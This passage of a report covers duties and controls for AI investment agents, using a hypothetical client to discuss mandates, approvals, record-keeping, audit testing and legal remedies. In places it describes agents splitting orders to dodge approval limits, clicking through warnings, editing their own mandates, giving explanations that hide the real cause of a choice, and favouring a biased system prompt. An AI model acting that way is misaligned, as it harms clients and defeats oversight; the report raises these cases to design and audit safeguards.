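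If the broker knows that an agent placed the order, it should hold the order, ask Ana its questions through its own app and wait for her reply. She would say that she has never invested and doesn't know what happens when a fund doubles an index's daily moves. The broker would then tell her that the fund is not appropriate for her, and she could cancel the order or confirm it herself. She might get a worse price because of the delay, but this hardly matters for money she plans to leave invested for ten years.

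### A mandate for Ana's agent

The broker's test applies only when an order arrives. A mandate can stop the order from being sent, and it can include the limits on money that the appropriateness test leaves out. For the $16,000, Ana's might look like this:

| Term | Ana's mandate | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted products | 40 funds, listed by identifier, none of them leveraged | Ask for a fund that isn't on the list |
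| Amount | $2,000 an order and $16,000 of new money in total | Send nine orders of $2,000 |
| Loss limit | Stop buying and contact Ana if her investments are worth $3,000 less than she paid | Feed the agent falling prices |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027 | Move the test clock to 2 June |
| Revocation | At any time from her phone, with effect before the next order | Revoke it while an order is pending |
| Fresh approval | Any new type of product, borrowing, payment to a new account or change to the mandate | Attempt each one |

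The list uses identifiers because a phrase like "low-risk funds" would leave the model to decide what the limit means. When losses reach the loss limit, the agent must stop and ask Ana, since an automatic sale could lock in a loss she is willing to wait out. The limit cannot guarantee a maximum loss, because prices may fall a long way before she replies. Setting it at $3,000 leaves some room above her $10,000 minimum.

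By the time Ana presses the revoke button, the agent may have placed standing orders or passed her login permissions to another program helping with the task. To complete the revocation, the deployer needs a list of everything the agent has set up in her name and has to cancel each item with the company that holds it.

Ordinary code should enforce these terms, preferably at the broker as well as in the agent, so that the limits still hold if someone takes control of the agent. Ana should also keep the roof money in an account that the agent can't access. The agent should not be able to edit its own mandate, even if it predicts that she would agree.

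A customer's signature on a mandate does not reduce the deployer's other duties. If the deployer owes her a suitability duty, a fund on the permitted list can still be unsuitable for her, just as accepting a recommendation doesn't make it suitable.

### When the agent should ask first

Suppose the agent places 40 orders in a year. Eight are purchases of $2,000 each, and the other 32 reinvest dividends of about $10. The deployer could have Ana approve every order, approve only those above a threshold, or review the orders afterwards.

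Approving every request makes sense at the start, when neither Ana nor the deployer knows how the agent will behave. It also produces the clearest evidence of what she agreed to. But she would have to answer 40 requests, most of them about trivial sums, and by the thirtieth she may well have stopped reading. An auditor can check for this by measuring how long she takes to respond. If she usually approves within a second or two, her approvals are very weak evidence of what she agreed to.

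With a threshold of $500, she would receive only eight requests, covering

$16,000 ÷ $16,320 ≈ 98%

of the money. This is probably the best arrangement for most users, but a threshold based on the size of each order has two gaps. The agent could split a $2,000 purchase into five orders of $400, so the limit should also apply to the week's running total. A small order can also commit her to something new, such as borrowing, which is why the mandate requires fresh approval for certain actions whatever their size.

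Review after the event works well for purchases made with dividends, because the sums are small, Ana can reverse the purchases cheaply, and she would see anything odd in a monthly summary. For larger trades, the harm may already have happened by the time she reads the summary. Dropping prior approval also turns the service into discretionary management, which brings fuller duties.

About 11 million UK adults, or one in five, are open to this kind of delegation, according to Retail Banker International, though those surveyed also worried about trust and control. A summary of the Mills Review by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard raises a longer-term problem called "cognitive offloading", in which people who delegate repeatedly become less able to judge what the AI produces. If that happens, the longer Ana relies on the agent, the worse she will get at reviewing its decisions after the event. The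 deployer could counter this by occasionally asking her to choose between two options before showing her the agent's choice.

### What the FCA expects and what payment protocols record

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and trials in its AI Lab. The call for clear limits on agents that O'Hanlon reported is part of this work.

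The FCA's separate expectations for agentic AI, as reported by Albu, give a clearer idea of what a firm would have to show. A firm should understand how much autonomy its system has, what risks this creates, which controls work in real time and under stress, and how customers can get help when something goes wrong. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. A deployer could test the controls with a drill that simulates a market crash, revokes several hundred mandates at once and times how long the agents take to stop trading.

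Payment protocols are the nearest thing to a standard format for mandates, although their developers designed them mainly for shopping. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a user who wants an agent to buy something in her absence cryptographically signs an "intent mandate". The mandate contains an ordinary-language description of what she wants, an expiry time and a setting for whether she must confirm the basket. It can also name permitted merchants and products. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month. It gives the merchant a payment credential that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

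These formats cover the amount, payee and expiry date reasonably well, but as first published they had no fields for a loss limit or for what the user knows about the product. A shopper buying a kettle needs neither, because she can't lose more than its price. But the assistant could buy $5,000 of the doubled fund with a valid signature, below the maximum amount and before the expiry date, and the payment record would show no problem.

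A signature also doesn't prove that Ana understood the text, only that someone with her device approved it. An investment mandate could borrow the signature and expiry time from these protocols and add the missing terms and a link to the client profile. The law firm Ashurst reports that the FCA is working with the Treasury to overhaul the legal framework for UK payments, including what agentic payments need.

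### Do warnings turn into routine clicks?

People who see a warning every week learn to click "continue" without heeding it. The e-book experiment described earlier gives some support for doubting that warnings work, because a warning and labels had little effect on what people chose. An agent could make the problem worse by clicking "continue" itself.

ESMA expects firms to monitor the share of warnings that are followed by a transaction, and to change their procedures where necessary. A broker could calculate this share separately for orders placed by agents. If 95% of warnings on agents' orders end in a trade, compared with 60% on orders that customers place themselves, the agents are probably clicking through the warnings. ESMA sets no acceptable level, and a high share is ambiguous because some customers knew what they wanted before they saw the warning.

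The better reply to the objection is to issue fewer warnings and require more than a click. Before confirming the order, Ana could answer one question: if the index falls by 10% on each of three days, how much of her $5,000 will be left? An ordinary index fund would leave her with $3,645, but the doubled fund falls by 20% each day, so the answer is

$5,000 × 0.80³ = $2,560.

She could still ask her assistant for the answer, and some people will. When a loss would do serious damage, a limit in code is more dependable than any warning.

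### Is it paternalistic to refuse?

Ana is an adult, and the money is hers. If she wants to put $5,000 into a risky fund after reading a clear warning, the appropriateness rules leave that choice to her. A deployer that blocks the purchase anyway will sometimes be wrong, because she may know things about her own life that she never told the agent.

This objection is much weaker if the refusal covers only what the agent does. A mandate that excludes leveraged funds stops the agent from buying one unasked, but Ana can still place the order herself. She also set the limit, as someone might tell a human broker never to buy on credit. She can change the mandate later, perhaps with a day's delay before riskier permissions take effect.

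The objection is stronger when the firm refuses. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to set criteria for deciding whether a client may proceed after a warning, for instance when the product is very complex or is the firm's own. Caution is sensible in those cases, but a firm could also use the criteria to turn away inexperienced customers because they are more likely to complain. The firm should therefore publish its criteria and tell Ana why it refused her, so that she can correct a mistake or take her order to another broker.

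## Keeping records and testing the agent

An examiner who doubts a human adviser's old recommendation can question the adviser. But if Ana complains in 2029 about a fund her AI agent chose in 2026, the deployer will probably have replaced the model several times. The deployer therefore needs records that let someone else reconstruct the decision. It also needs tests that can reveal faults before clients find them.

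### What American brokers must keep

The SEC's Rule 17a-3 requires a broker to make an account record for each individual whose account requires suitability judgements. The record includes the customer's date of birth, employment, annual income, net worth (excluding her home) and investment objectives. The broker must send her a copy within 30 days of opening the account and at least every 36 months after that, and ask her to correct any mistakes.

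This check could easily miss Ana's roof, because the account record doesn't have to include her time horizon or large bills. She could confirm every entry while the agent still lacked the fact that matters most. If she opened the account on 1 December 2026, the second copy might not arrive until late 2029, more than a year after the roof is due. A deployer would do better to show her the full profile once a year.

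When a customer receives recommendations, the broker must also record all the information it collects from and gives to that customer under Regulation Best Interest. If Ana mentioned the roof in a chat, that message belongs in her file. The broker must also record when it gave her Form CRS, a short summary of its services, fees and conflicts.

Parts of the rule assume a human is involved. For a discretionary account, the broker needs dated signatures from the customer and from each natural person given authority to trade. Software can't sign, so the employee responsible for the agent's trades should sign instead.

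Under Rule 17a-4, reproduced in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), brokers must keep business communications for three years, and account records and Regulation Best Interest records for at least six. The six years run from the date the account closed or the date the broker collected, provided, replaced or updated the information, whichever is earlier. A broker could therefore delete Ana's 2026 profile in December 2032, although she plans to stay invested until about 2036. The broker should keep it for as long as she holds the investment.

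A broker must keep electronic records in a form that cannot be altered, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion that lets the broker re-create the original. The trail must identify the individual who made a change "if applicable". When an agent edits a profile, the deployer should record which software component made the change.

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has retention rules specific to AI, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers reported in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The general rules therefore apply, but it is less clear which of an agent's intermediate steps count as records. Ana's messages are communications, but a discarded draft or a query to a price database may not be. It is safest to keep such drafts and queries for as long as the messages.

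### The suitability report and other European records

Under MiFID II, a firm that advises a retail client must give her a suitability report before the transaction. In the report, the firm outlines its advice and explains how the advice fits her objectives and circumstances, including how long she will invest, her knowledge and experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. The firm must also state whether she is likely to need periodic reviews. If the client deals at a distance and the firm can't deliver the report in time, it may send the report immediately after the transaction, provided she agreed to this and had the option of delaying the transaction. An agent can write the report in seconds, so its deployer should rarely need this exception.

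The firm must provide the report in a durable medium, meaning one that lets the client store the report and consult it later, unchanged. Better Regulation's *Question 3 Suitability report* (2019) reproduces ESMA's answer that a website can qualify if it meets this definition and the firm notifies the client. A chat message that disappears when the session ends would not qualify.

A language model can write a convincing suitability report for almost any fund. If it writes in Ana's report that fund X "matches your long-term goals", the same sentence would also be true of fund Y, which is more expensive. A reviewer can test for this by replacing fund X's name with fund Y's throughout the report. If every sentence is still true, the report doesn't explain why fund X was chosen over fund Y.

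Firms must also keep records of their suitability and appropriateness assessments. A supervisor must be able to reconstruct each key stage of a transaction and see what a record contained before any correction. Firms must keep phone recordings and electronic communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the supervisor asks.

ESMA hasn't settled who gives the advice when software does part of the work. ESMA's *Personal recommendation and suitability statement* (2026) is a question submitted on 10 March about whether the adviser is the person who communicates the recommendation when partly automated systems assess suitability or generate the report. ESMA rejected the question without answering it. It also rejected two companion questions, one about split workflows and one about whether a supervisor must sign off the report in a digital process. The rejections don't favour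 either reading, so a firm should decide who is responsible for each recommendation and record that person's name.

### What ESMA and FINRA expect of AI systems

In its statement *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (30 May 2024), ESMA expects investment firms to keep records of how their AI systems reach decisions, which data and algorithms they use, any later modifications, and related complaints. Firms should test algorithms and their outcomes for accuracy, fairness and reliability in various market conditions, and periodically stress-test them in extreme ones. The amount of testing should reflect the system's scale, complexity and risk. The statement, which ESMA calls initial guidance, does not prescribe a log format or a pass mark for the tests.

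FINRA's annual oversight report of 9 December 2025 was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In its report, FINRA (2025) suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people review the model's outputs. It warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and asks firms to consider how they will track the agent's actions and decisions.

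Seven weeks later, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert described the types of agent that member firms were beginning to explore, including agents that devise trading strategies and execute the trades. He observed that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

Neither FINRA document creates new requirements, so a broker that stores no prompts has not broken a rule for that reason alone, unless the prompts are themselves communications it must keep. But it may struggle to show that it met its existing duties. The SEC's examiners also plan to check whether firms' use of AI is consistent with those duties, according to *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026). In an industry survey cited there, about 72% of investment advisers reported more compliance testing of AI, though the figure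 doesn't measure the quality of the tests.

### A record of one purchase

Suppose the agent recommends that Ana put a first $2,000 into fund X, and she approves the order. A useful record would look something like this:

| Item | Entry | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Client profile | Version 3, dated 3 December 2026; no mandatory fact missing | The messages and documents behind each fact |
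| Mandate | Version 1; allows fund X and $2,000 an order; expires 1 June 2027 | The mandate Ana signed |
| Options considered | Savings account, fund X, fund Y; two riskier funds excluded by her loss limit | Product data saved that day |
| Yearly costs | $4 for fund X; $19 for fund Y; $120 for the agent in either case | The funds' cost documents and Ana's bill |
| Payments to the deployer | None from fund X; 0.50% a year from fund Y's manager | The register of payments |
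| Versions | Model, system prompt and ranking code, each with its own number | The release log |
| Reason | Cheapest of the equivalent funds that pass her loss limit | A fresh calculation |
| Warning | "In a bad case, this $2,000 could fall to $1,250" | A copy of the screen Ana saw |
| Approval | Ana, by phone, 4 December 2026 at 10:42, 50 seconds after the warning | Login and approval logs |

The record should contain copies of product documents, because a link may later lead to a different version. It should also identify the prompt and model versions, since a change to either can change the advice. The deployer should keep similar records when the agent recommends nothing or when code blocks an order. Records of completed purchases alone would omit the agent's good refusals and its failed attempts to exceed the mandate.

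A model can give a plausible explanation that leaves out what actually caused its choice, so its explanation alone is not sufficient evidence. The auditor can test the stated reason by changing the relevant fact in a copy of the case. If the agent chose fund X because it was cheaper, it should choose fund Y when fund X's charge is raised to 1.20%.

### An early procedure for fiduciary AI

Before testing an agent, an auditor has to establish whom it should serve and what would count as serving them well. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, offered a procedure for designing or auditing an AI system whose operator owes duties of loyalty and care. It has six steps, and the answers to the early ones shape the later ones:

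1. Context. What is the system for, and which roles and rules apply? Ana's agent gives investment advice, so securities law applies.
2. Identification. Who are the principals, meaning the people it must serve? Ana is one, but fund Y's manager is not.
3. Assessment. How does the system estimate the principals' interests, and from what data?
4. Aggregation. If there are several principals, such as a couple with a joint account, whose interests prevail in a conflict?
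5. Loyalty. Do the system's actions align with those interests?
6. Care. How prudent should the system be in this context?

Assessment is especially difficult. A system can't reliably infer Ana's goals from her behaviour alone, because many different goals can explain it. She may never have invested because she dislikes risk, because nobody explained funds to her or because she had no spare money. People may also want a fiduciary because they have trouble acting in their own interest. Benthall and Shekman therefore suggest combining data about clients with legal standards for what a reasonable person in their position would want. They advise against letting a system keep learning its objective while it operates, because it could manipulate the people it learns from.

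They also ask how heavily the system discounts the future. In reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, a reward *t* years away counts for β^t of its full value, where β is between 0 and 1. With a yearly β of 0.98, a dollar that Ana receives in ten years counts as 82 cents. With a β of 0.90, it counts as 35 cents, so the agent would give much less weight to her savings at 68. An auditor can read β in the training specification, but deciding whether it suits Ana takes judgement.

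The procedure is good for exposing questions that a developer has skipped, but it is weaker as an audit because the question "Is the system aligned with the principals' interests?" restates the duty without showing how to check whether the system meets it. The paper describes using its questions as "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance in such an unsettled area of law.

### An audit in five steps

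An audit needs tests that two people would score the same way. The criteria below are proposals, since none of the regulators above has set a pass mark for consumer agents.

| Step | What the auditor does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the specification | Match each duty to a control, a test and a responsible person | No duty lacks any of the three, and hard limits run outside the model |
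| 2. Replay logged cases | Rerun 100 random decisions, ten times each, from the saved inputs | Every calculated figure matches, and no replay breaks a hard limit |
| 3. Run paired-profile tests | Change one fact about a simulated client | The action changes when it should and otherwise varies no more than usual |
| 4. Simulate difficult clients | Leave out or contradict a necessary fact in 300 different cases | The agent never recommends or trades before resolving the problem |
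| 5. Sample live outcomes | Have two reviewers separately judge 300 random decisions | Neither reviewer finds a serious failure |

The specification comes first because a tester without a written standard may accept any answer that seems sensible. It should define a serious failure before anyone sees the results. For Ana's agent, the definition might include investing money she needs within five years, exceeding the mandate or advising her when a mandatory fact is missing.

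Replaying logged cases shows whether the records are complete and how much the advice depends on chance. If the agent recommended fund X to Ana but chooses the savings account in four of ten replays, the deployer should find out why. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the auditor can still check the inputs and calculations but can't replay the model's choice. A new agent has no logged cases, so its deployer could start with anonymised cases from human advisers.

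A paired-profile test changes one fact about a simulated client and checks whether the agent's action changes as it should. Ana's case gives these pairs:

| Change to Ana's profile | Expected result |
|---|---|
| She has no roof to pay for | The sum free for investment rises from $16,000 to $31,000 |
| She needs the $16,000 in two years, not ten | The agent leaves it in savings |
| She could accept a fall to $6,000, not $10,000 | The global share fund becomes eligible |
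| She has a different first name | No change |
| Her messages suggest that she rarely compares prices | No change |

The payment-swap test works the same way, but changes the deployer's circumstances instead of the client's. Auditors should also change some facts together, because an agent may handle a shorter horizon and a lower income separately but mishandle the combination. Ten facts make 45 pairs, which is few enough for software to test.

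The fourth step should include simulated clients who reveal facts at awkward moments. Ana might approve the purchase and then write, before the order goes out, "Oh, the roofer wants his money in March now," and the agent should hold the order. Others should refuse to give their income, answer a different question or contradict something they said 20 messages earlier.

The auditor needs a random sample of live outcomes to estimate how often the agent fails. A separate sample of complaints, cancelled orders and ignored warnings will probably contain more failures per case, but it can't provide that estimate. Reviewers should judge each decision without knowing how the investment performed.

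### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the agent passes all 300 tests in one of these steps. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If an agent completes about 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of tests completed without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tests, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

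A failure rate just under 1% may still be far too high. If 100,000 clients each receive one recommendation a year, almost 1,000 of those recommendations would be failures. A small test can also miss rare harms entirely. If an agent empties a client's reserve once in 10,000 cases, 300 tests have only a 3% chance of catching it. For harms this serious, a limit in ordinary code is better protection than a larger sample, because programmers can test the limit at its exact boundary and inspect every route by which an order could bypass it.

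One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. To bring the bound below 1% with one failure, the auditor needs about 475 tests. The number of tests should be fixed in advance, because a deployer that keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance. If the deployer repairs the agent after a failure, it should start again with new cases.

Independence is the assumption that auditors are most likely to break. Running ten profiles 30 times each produces 300 results, but if every repeat of a profile gives the same answer, the auditor has really tested only ten clients. Ten clean results put the upper bound at

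1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they miss one in five, the bound after 300 clean results rises from 0.99% to about 1.24%. An automated judge can miss a much larger share, as Maier and colleagues found with theirs.

### Simulated clients and model updates

The 1% bound applies only to clients like those in the test. Simulated clients tend to have clear goals and complete biographies. Real clients forget debts, feel embarrassed about their income, answer two questions at once and leave halfway through. A language model simulating the client may also interpret the agent's wording more accurately than a first-time investor would, especially if the agent runs on the same model.

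If clients consent, a deployer can reduce this problem by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. If real clients skip 15% of the questions and simulated ones skip 1%, the simulation is too easy. Tests with inexperienced people are slower and more expensive, but they can reveal misunderstandings that no one thought to simulate.

A model update can invalidate earlier test results even if the new model is better on average. Suppose the old model failed ten of 1,000 test cases and the new one fails five. All five may be cases that the old model handled correctly, and one of them may involve money for a roof. Changes to the system prompt, the tools or the product data can also invalidate results. The deployer should therefore record the exact versions used in each test and repeat the full set before releasing a new model. After a small change of wording, it could reasonably repeat only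 the tests of hard limits and a random sample of the rest.

If the developer can change a hosted model without notice, the deployer may not know when its test results no longer apply. The deployer's contract should guarantee a fixed version or advance notice of changes. Running the same small set of test cases every day would help detect unannounced changes.

### Do models understand fiduciary duties?

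Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, ran an early experiment on whether models recognise a breach of fiduciary duty. He selected the 1,000 opinions that discussed fiduciary duties most extensively from more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach. An OpenAI model turned each opinion into steps, with a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. Just over 500 opinions remained after filtering. Models then had to predict from the situation and the action whether the court's view was positive or negative.

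In one example, a bank left members of its staff pension plan in expensive funds when cheaper ones offered identical management. The label was negative, and the case closely resembles the choice between funds Y and X. OpenAI's newest model at the time predicted 78% of the labels correctly, its predecessor 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 only 27%. A model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%.

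The trend was promising, but the model that scored 78% had also written the labels, so it was partly predicting its own reading of the opinions. Paralegals had not finished checking the labels when Nay published these provisional results. Several steps in the pension example describe what the plaintiffs alleged, so a "negative" label may not reflect a court's final finding.

Nay proposed using such legal standards in instructions. A client could ask an agent to maximise her chance of a comfortable retirement "and serve as a fiduciary to me". The phrase would cover many requirements she couldn't list in advance, such as not leaving all her wealth in assets she can't sell.

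Later evaluations give reason to doubt that an instruction is enough. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, telling models to put the customer first did not work reliably. A model could therefore identify recommending an overpriced fund as a breach of duty and still recommend the fund when the system prompt favours it.

The newer evaluations measure behaviour more directly than label-prediction tests do, but each covers only part of the job. Takayanagi and colleagues tested how well models question people, the portfolio benchmark tested selection for a stated objective, and *OpenPM* followed a series of trades. Randall also reports research by DeepVest, which sells an AI platform to financial advisers. The research found that general-purpose tools fell short on about 85% of real investment tasks, and that several gave different answers to identical prompts in different sessions.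 DeepVest has an obvious interest in the first result, but a deployer can easily test its own agent for the second.

Good results on separate parts can also hide a weak whole. If an agent questions clients, selects products, controls conflicts and monitors trades correctly 95% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right in only

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of cases. A deployer should therefore run at least some of its tests from Ana's first message to the final order, and score the whole case as a failure if any part of it fails.

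## Enforcing the duties, and the evidence that they change conduct

If a US broker's agent puts the $15,000 for Ana's roof into a share fund and share prices fall by a third, she will have $10,000 when the roofer's bill arrives in June 2028. The log records that she told the agent about the roof, so the broker will struggle to defend the purchase. But she gets the other $5,000 back only if someone makes the broker pay. A regulator's fine may not include compensation for her, though she can win it without the regulator's involvement.

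### From supervision to compensation

The brokerage firm has the first chance to catch a mistake. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a member firm to supervise its associated persons, using written procedures and named supervisors. Software is not an associated person, but Regulation Best Interest separately requires the firm to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the regulation. That requirement applies to the firm's recommendations even if no employee made them.

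Examiners from the SEC, FINRA and the states inspect firms' records and can refer serious faults for enforcement. Randall reports that they increasingly use AI tools to find inconsistencies in firms' disclosures. Examiners would easily catch a deployer that advertises "no hidden fees" while its accounts show income from fund managers.

| Route | Who starts it | What Ana could receive |
|---|---|---|
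| Internal supervision | The firm | A correction, or a refund if the firm offers one |
| Examination | A regulator | Usually nothing directly |
| Enforcement action | A regulator | Sometimes a share of the money the firm gives up |
| Arbitration or a court claim | Ana | Damages |
| Ombudsman complaint, where one exists | Ana | Compensation without going to court |

### What an American customer can claim

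When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it said it did not believe the rule created a new private right of action, so Ana can't expect to sue the broker for breaching the rule. She would instead claim negligence or breach of fiduciary duty under state law, and she might also claim fraud if the advice was dishonest.

She would probably bring the claim in FINRA arbitration, because brokers' customer agreements usually require it. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) explain in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* that customers who have signed no such agreement can go to court. They add that arbitrators must typically follow applicable state and federal law, and that a claim can be costly for an adviser even if it fails.

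The conduct rules can still help Ana show what a careful broker would have done. In *Ginzkey et al v. National Securities Corporation* (2022), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, investors suing for negligence cited FINRA's rules to establish the standard of care, but did not sue for breach of the rules themselves. The court refused to dismiss the case, certified the investors as a class and denied the broker's first request for judgment without a trial. Ana's lawyer could try the same approach with Regulation Best Interest, though another court might rule differently.

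State law also affects what duties the broker owes her. Some state courts treat brokers as fiduciaries and others do not. In August 2023 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a state rule that imposes a fiduciary standard on brokers. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argued in a commentary, *The United States Supreme Court Should Grant a Writ of Certiorari*, that the US Supreme Court should overturn that decision.

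The Investment Advisers Act imposes a broad duty on advisers but gives clients only a narrow claim. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that a client can ask a court to void an unlawful advisory contract and return the fees, but can't claim damages under the Act for investment losses. If Ana pays an unregistered assistant $10 a month for a year, she might recover the $120 but still be $5,000 short for the roof. She would have to seek the rest under state law.

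### Genil and the national courts

The EU wrote detailed suitability rules but left national law to decide most of what happens to a client's contract when a firm breaks them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-604/11* (2013), usually called Genil v. Bankinter. Two Spanish companies had bought interest-rate swaps from banks, and a Madrid court asked what should happen to the contracts if the banks had skipped the assessments that the first MiFID directive required.

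The Court of Justice answered that, where EU legislation does not set the contractual consequences, each member state decides them, subject to two principles. Equivalence means a state may not treat these claims less favourably than similar claims under its own law, so a special two-month deadline for suitability claims would probably breach it. Effectiveness means a state may not make the claims practically impossible to win. Requiring Ana to prove how the agent's ranking code worked, with no right to see the code or its logs, might well breach that principle.

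Busch (2017), in *The private law effect of MiFID*, reads the judgment to mean that civil courts cannot be more lenient than the directive. On that reading, a court could not reject Ana's claim on the ground that, in her case, the firm had no real need to ask about her circumstances. Article 69(2) of MiFID II now requires member states to have mechanisms for compensating clients or otherwise remedying their losses from a breach, but still leaves the terms to national law.

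Spanish cases show how much those terms matter. In December 2014 the Supreme Court held that a missing suitability or appropriateness test does not by itself void the contract, according to Iberian Lawyer's *Two judgments on cancelling investment product contracts*. Courts can instead presume from the missing test that the client misunderstood what she was buying. If the presumption stands, a court can undo the purchase because of her mistake.

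A client can also ask for the wrong remedy. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Voiding and termination of contract as remedies for a breach of duties* (2017) describes a client who bought a foreign bank's preferred bonds from Bankinter and asked the court to void the purchase or, failing that, to terminate the contract for breach. In September 2017 Spain's Supreme Court held that termination was not an adequate remedy for a failure to inform him beforehand. The law firm thinks the court had no basis for ruling termination out. The same breach by an agent sold across the EU can therefore expose its deployer to quite different claims in two countries.

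### Senior managers and the ombudsman in the UK

UK law can hold a named person responsible as well as the firm. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm allocates its main responsibilities to individual senior managers. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, the FCA can take action against that manager, but it must show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

No firm told Mills that this model of accountability should change, though many are working out how to comply as they automate more. For Ana's agent, a manager's reasonable steps might include reading the test results before a release, acting on a rise in complaints and keeping a working way to stop the agent. A manager who approved a model update without asking whether anyone had rerun the tests would have a poor defence. The defence would be much stronger if the manager had taken all these steps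 and the fault was unforeseeable.

If Ana were a UK customer, she would first complain to the firm and could then take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. If she accepts the ombudsman's decision, the firm has to comply. UK legislation also lets private individuals sue an authorised firm for losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules, including those on suitability. This gives them a more direct court claim than Regulation Best Interest does. The ombudsman is more practical for a $5,000 claim, since a lawyer could easily cost that much. But the ombudsman generally can't take complaints against an assistant's developer that is outside the regulatory perimeter.

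### Where Ana could recover her loss

Mills warns that it becomes harder to tell who is accountable when models change over time and firms depend on model providers and external agents. It is easier if one starts with the company that promised Ana a service and then asks whether that company can recover its costs from anyone else.

| What happened | Where Ana could claim | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
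| A broker's own agent put the roof money into shares | The broker | Good, for about $5,000 |
| The agent did so after the developer changed the model | Still the broker | Good; the broker may have its own claim against the developer |
| An outside assistant picked the fund and a US broker executed the order | The company that offers the assistant | Uncertain; a claim against the broker is weak |
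| An outside assistant ordered a leveraged fund and an EU broker gave no warning | The broker | Possible, if she would have heeded a warning |
| A firm's agent recommended fund Y instead of fund X | The firm | A plausible claim, but for only about $120 a year |
| Fund X suited her and fell with the market | Nobody | None |

In the second row, the developer's mistake does not excuse the broker. The broker chose the model, decided to use it with customers and could have tested the new version. Its contract with the developer can determine which company ultimately pays, but Ana isn't a party to that contract and shouldn't have to wait for the companies to settle their dispute.

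She is in a weaker position if she used an outside assistant. She can try suing the company that offers it for negligence, breach of contract or misleading marketing, but the company will point to terms that disclaim investment advice. If the company licensed the model from another developer, she will usually have no contract with that developer.

Product liability law doesn't help much either. The EU's revised directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a purely financial loss like Ana's.

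Even a strong claim covers only the loss that the breach caused. If the same broker's agent had also put Ana's $16,000 into fund X and that money had lost value, she would probably recover nothing for it, because the fund was suitable for that money. An arbitrator would compare her actual results with those of suitable advice, which for the roof money would have been to use a savings account. The separate goals in her profile would therefore help calculate damages as well as choose investments.

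The claim over fund Y fails in practice because nobody hires a lawyer to recover $120. But if 10,000 clients each lose that much, the deployer's agent costs them $1.2 million a year. Software repeats a fault more uniformly than a sales force does, so regulators and class actions matter more for this kind of harm than individual complaints do.

### How the SEC set out to prove a breach of care

The SEC filed its first federal court action under Regulation Best Interest in June 2022, against Western International Securities, a California broker, and five of its representatives. The SEC did not have to prove that they meant any harm, because negligence is enough to breach the care obligation, according to Perkins Coie's *SEC's First Reg BI Lawsuit Takes Strong Position*.

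The case concerned L Bonds, unrated bonds from GWG Holdings that paid between 5.5% and 8.5% a year. GWG's prospectus described them as high-risk and suitable only for people with substantial resources who would not need the money back early. Western's representatives sold about $13.3 million of them to retail customers between July 2020 and April 2021, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022). GWG missed payments in January 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that April.

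The SEC accepted that the bonds might suit some customers, and it did not base its case on the bonds' failure. It alleged first that the representatives did not understand what they were selling. GWG had largely stopped buying life insurance policies and moved into lending against hard-to-sell assets, but two of the five representatives still believed it was investing in policies, and three thought the policies directly secured the bonds. Western's chief compliance officer had a detailed report on the risks and did not pass it on to the people selling the bonds.

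The SEC then compared the bonds with the recorded profiles of at least seven customers. One was a 79-year-old retired truck driver with an income of $35,000, a moderate risk tolerance and limited knowledge of investing. He put $100,000 into the bonds, a third of his liquid net worth. The representative justified this in writing by saying that the customer wanted more interest than the 0.05% his savings account paid. That was true, but the same reason would have justified almost any investment with a higher rate.

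Western's review process is the most useful part of the case for anyone designing an agent. A supervisor checked that the forms were complete and that the purchase was no more than 10% of the customer's net worth. The compliance department then checked for missing signatures and, if the purchase exceeded 10%, for an explanation. The SEC alleged that the department never examined whether a purchase was in the customer's best interest. The truck driver's $100,000 purchase passed this review because it was exactly 10% of his net worth.

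| What the SEC alleged | The equivalent fault in an agent |
|---|---|
| Four of the five representatives had trained on an earlier issue of the bonds | The product record predates a change in the product |
| The risk report stayed with the compliance officer | The deployer's research never reaches the data that the model uses |
| A customer whose net worth was too low for a larger purchase then reported $800,000 in gold, and nobody checked | The profile changes just before an order that it would have blocked |
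| Reviewers checked that the forms were complete | The gate checks only that each field contains something |
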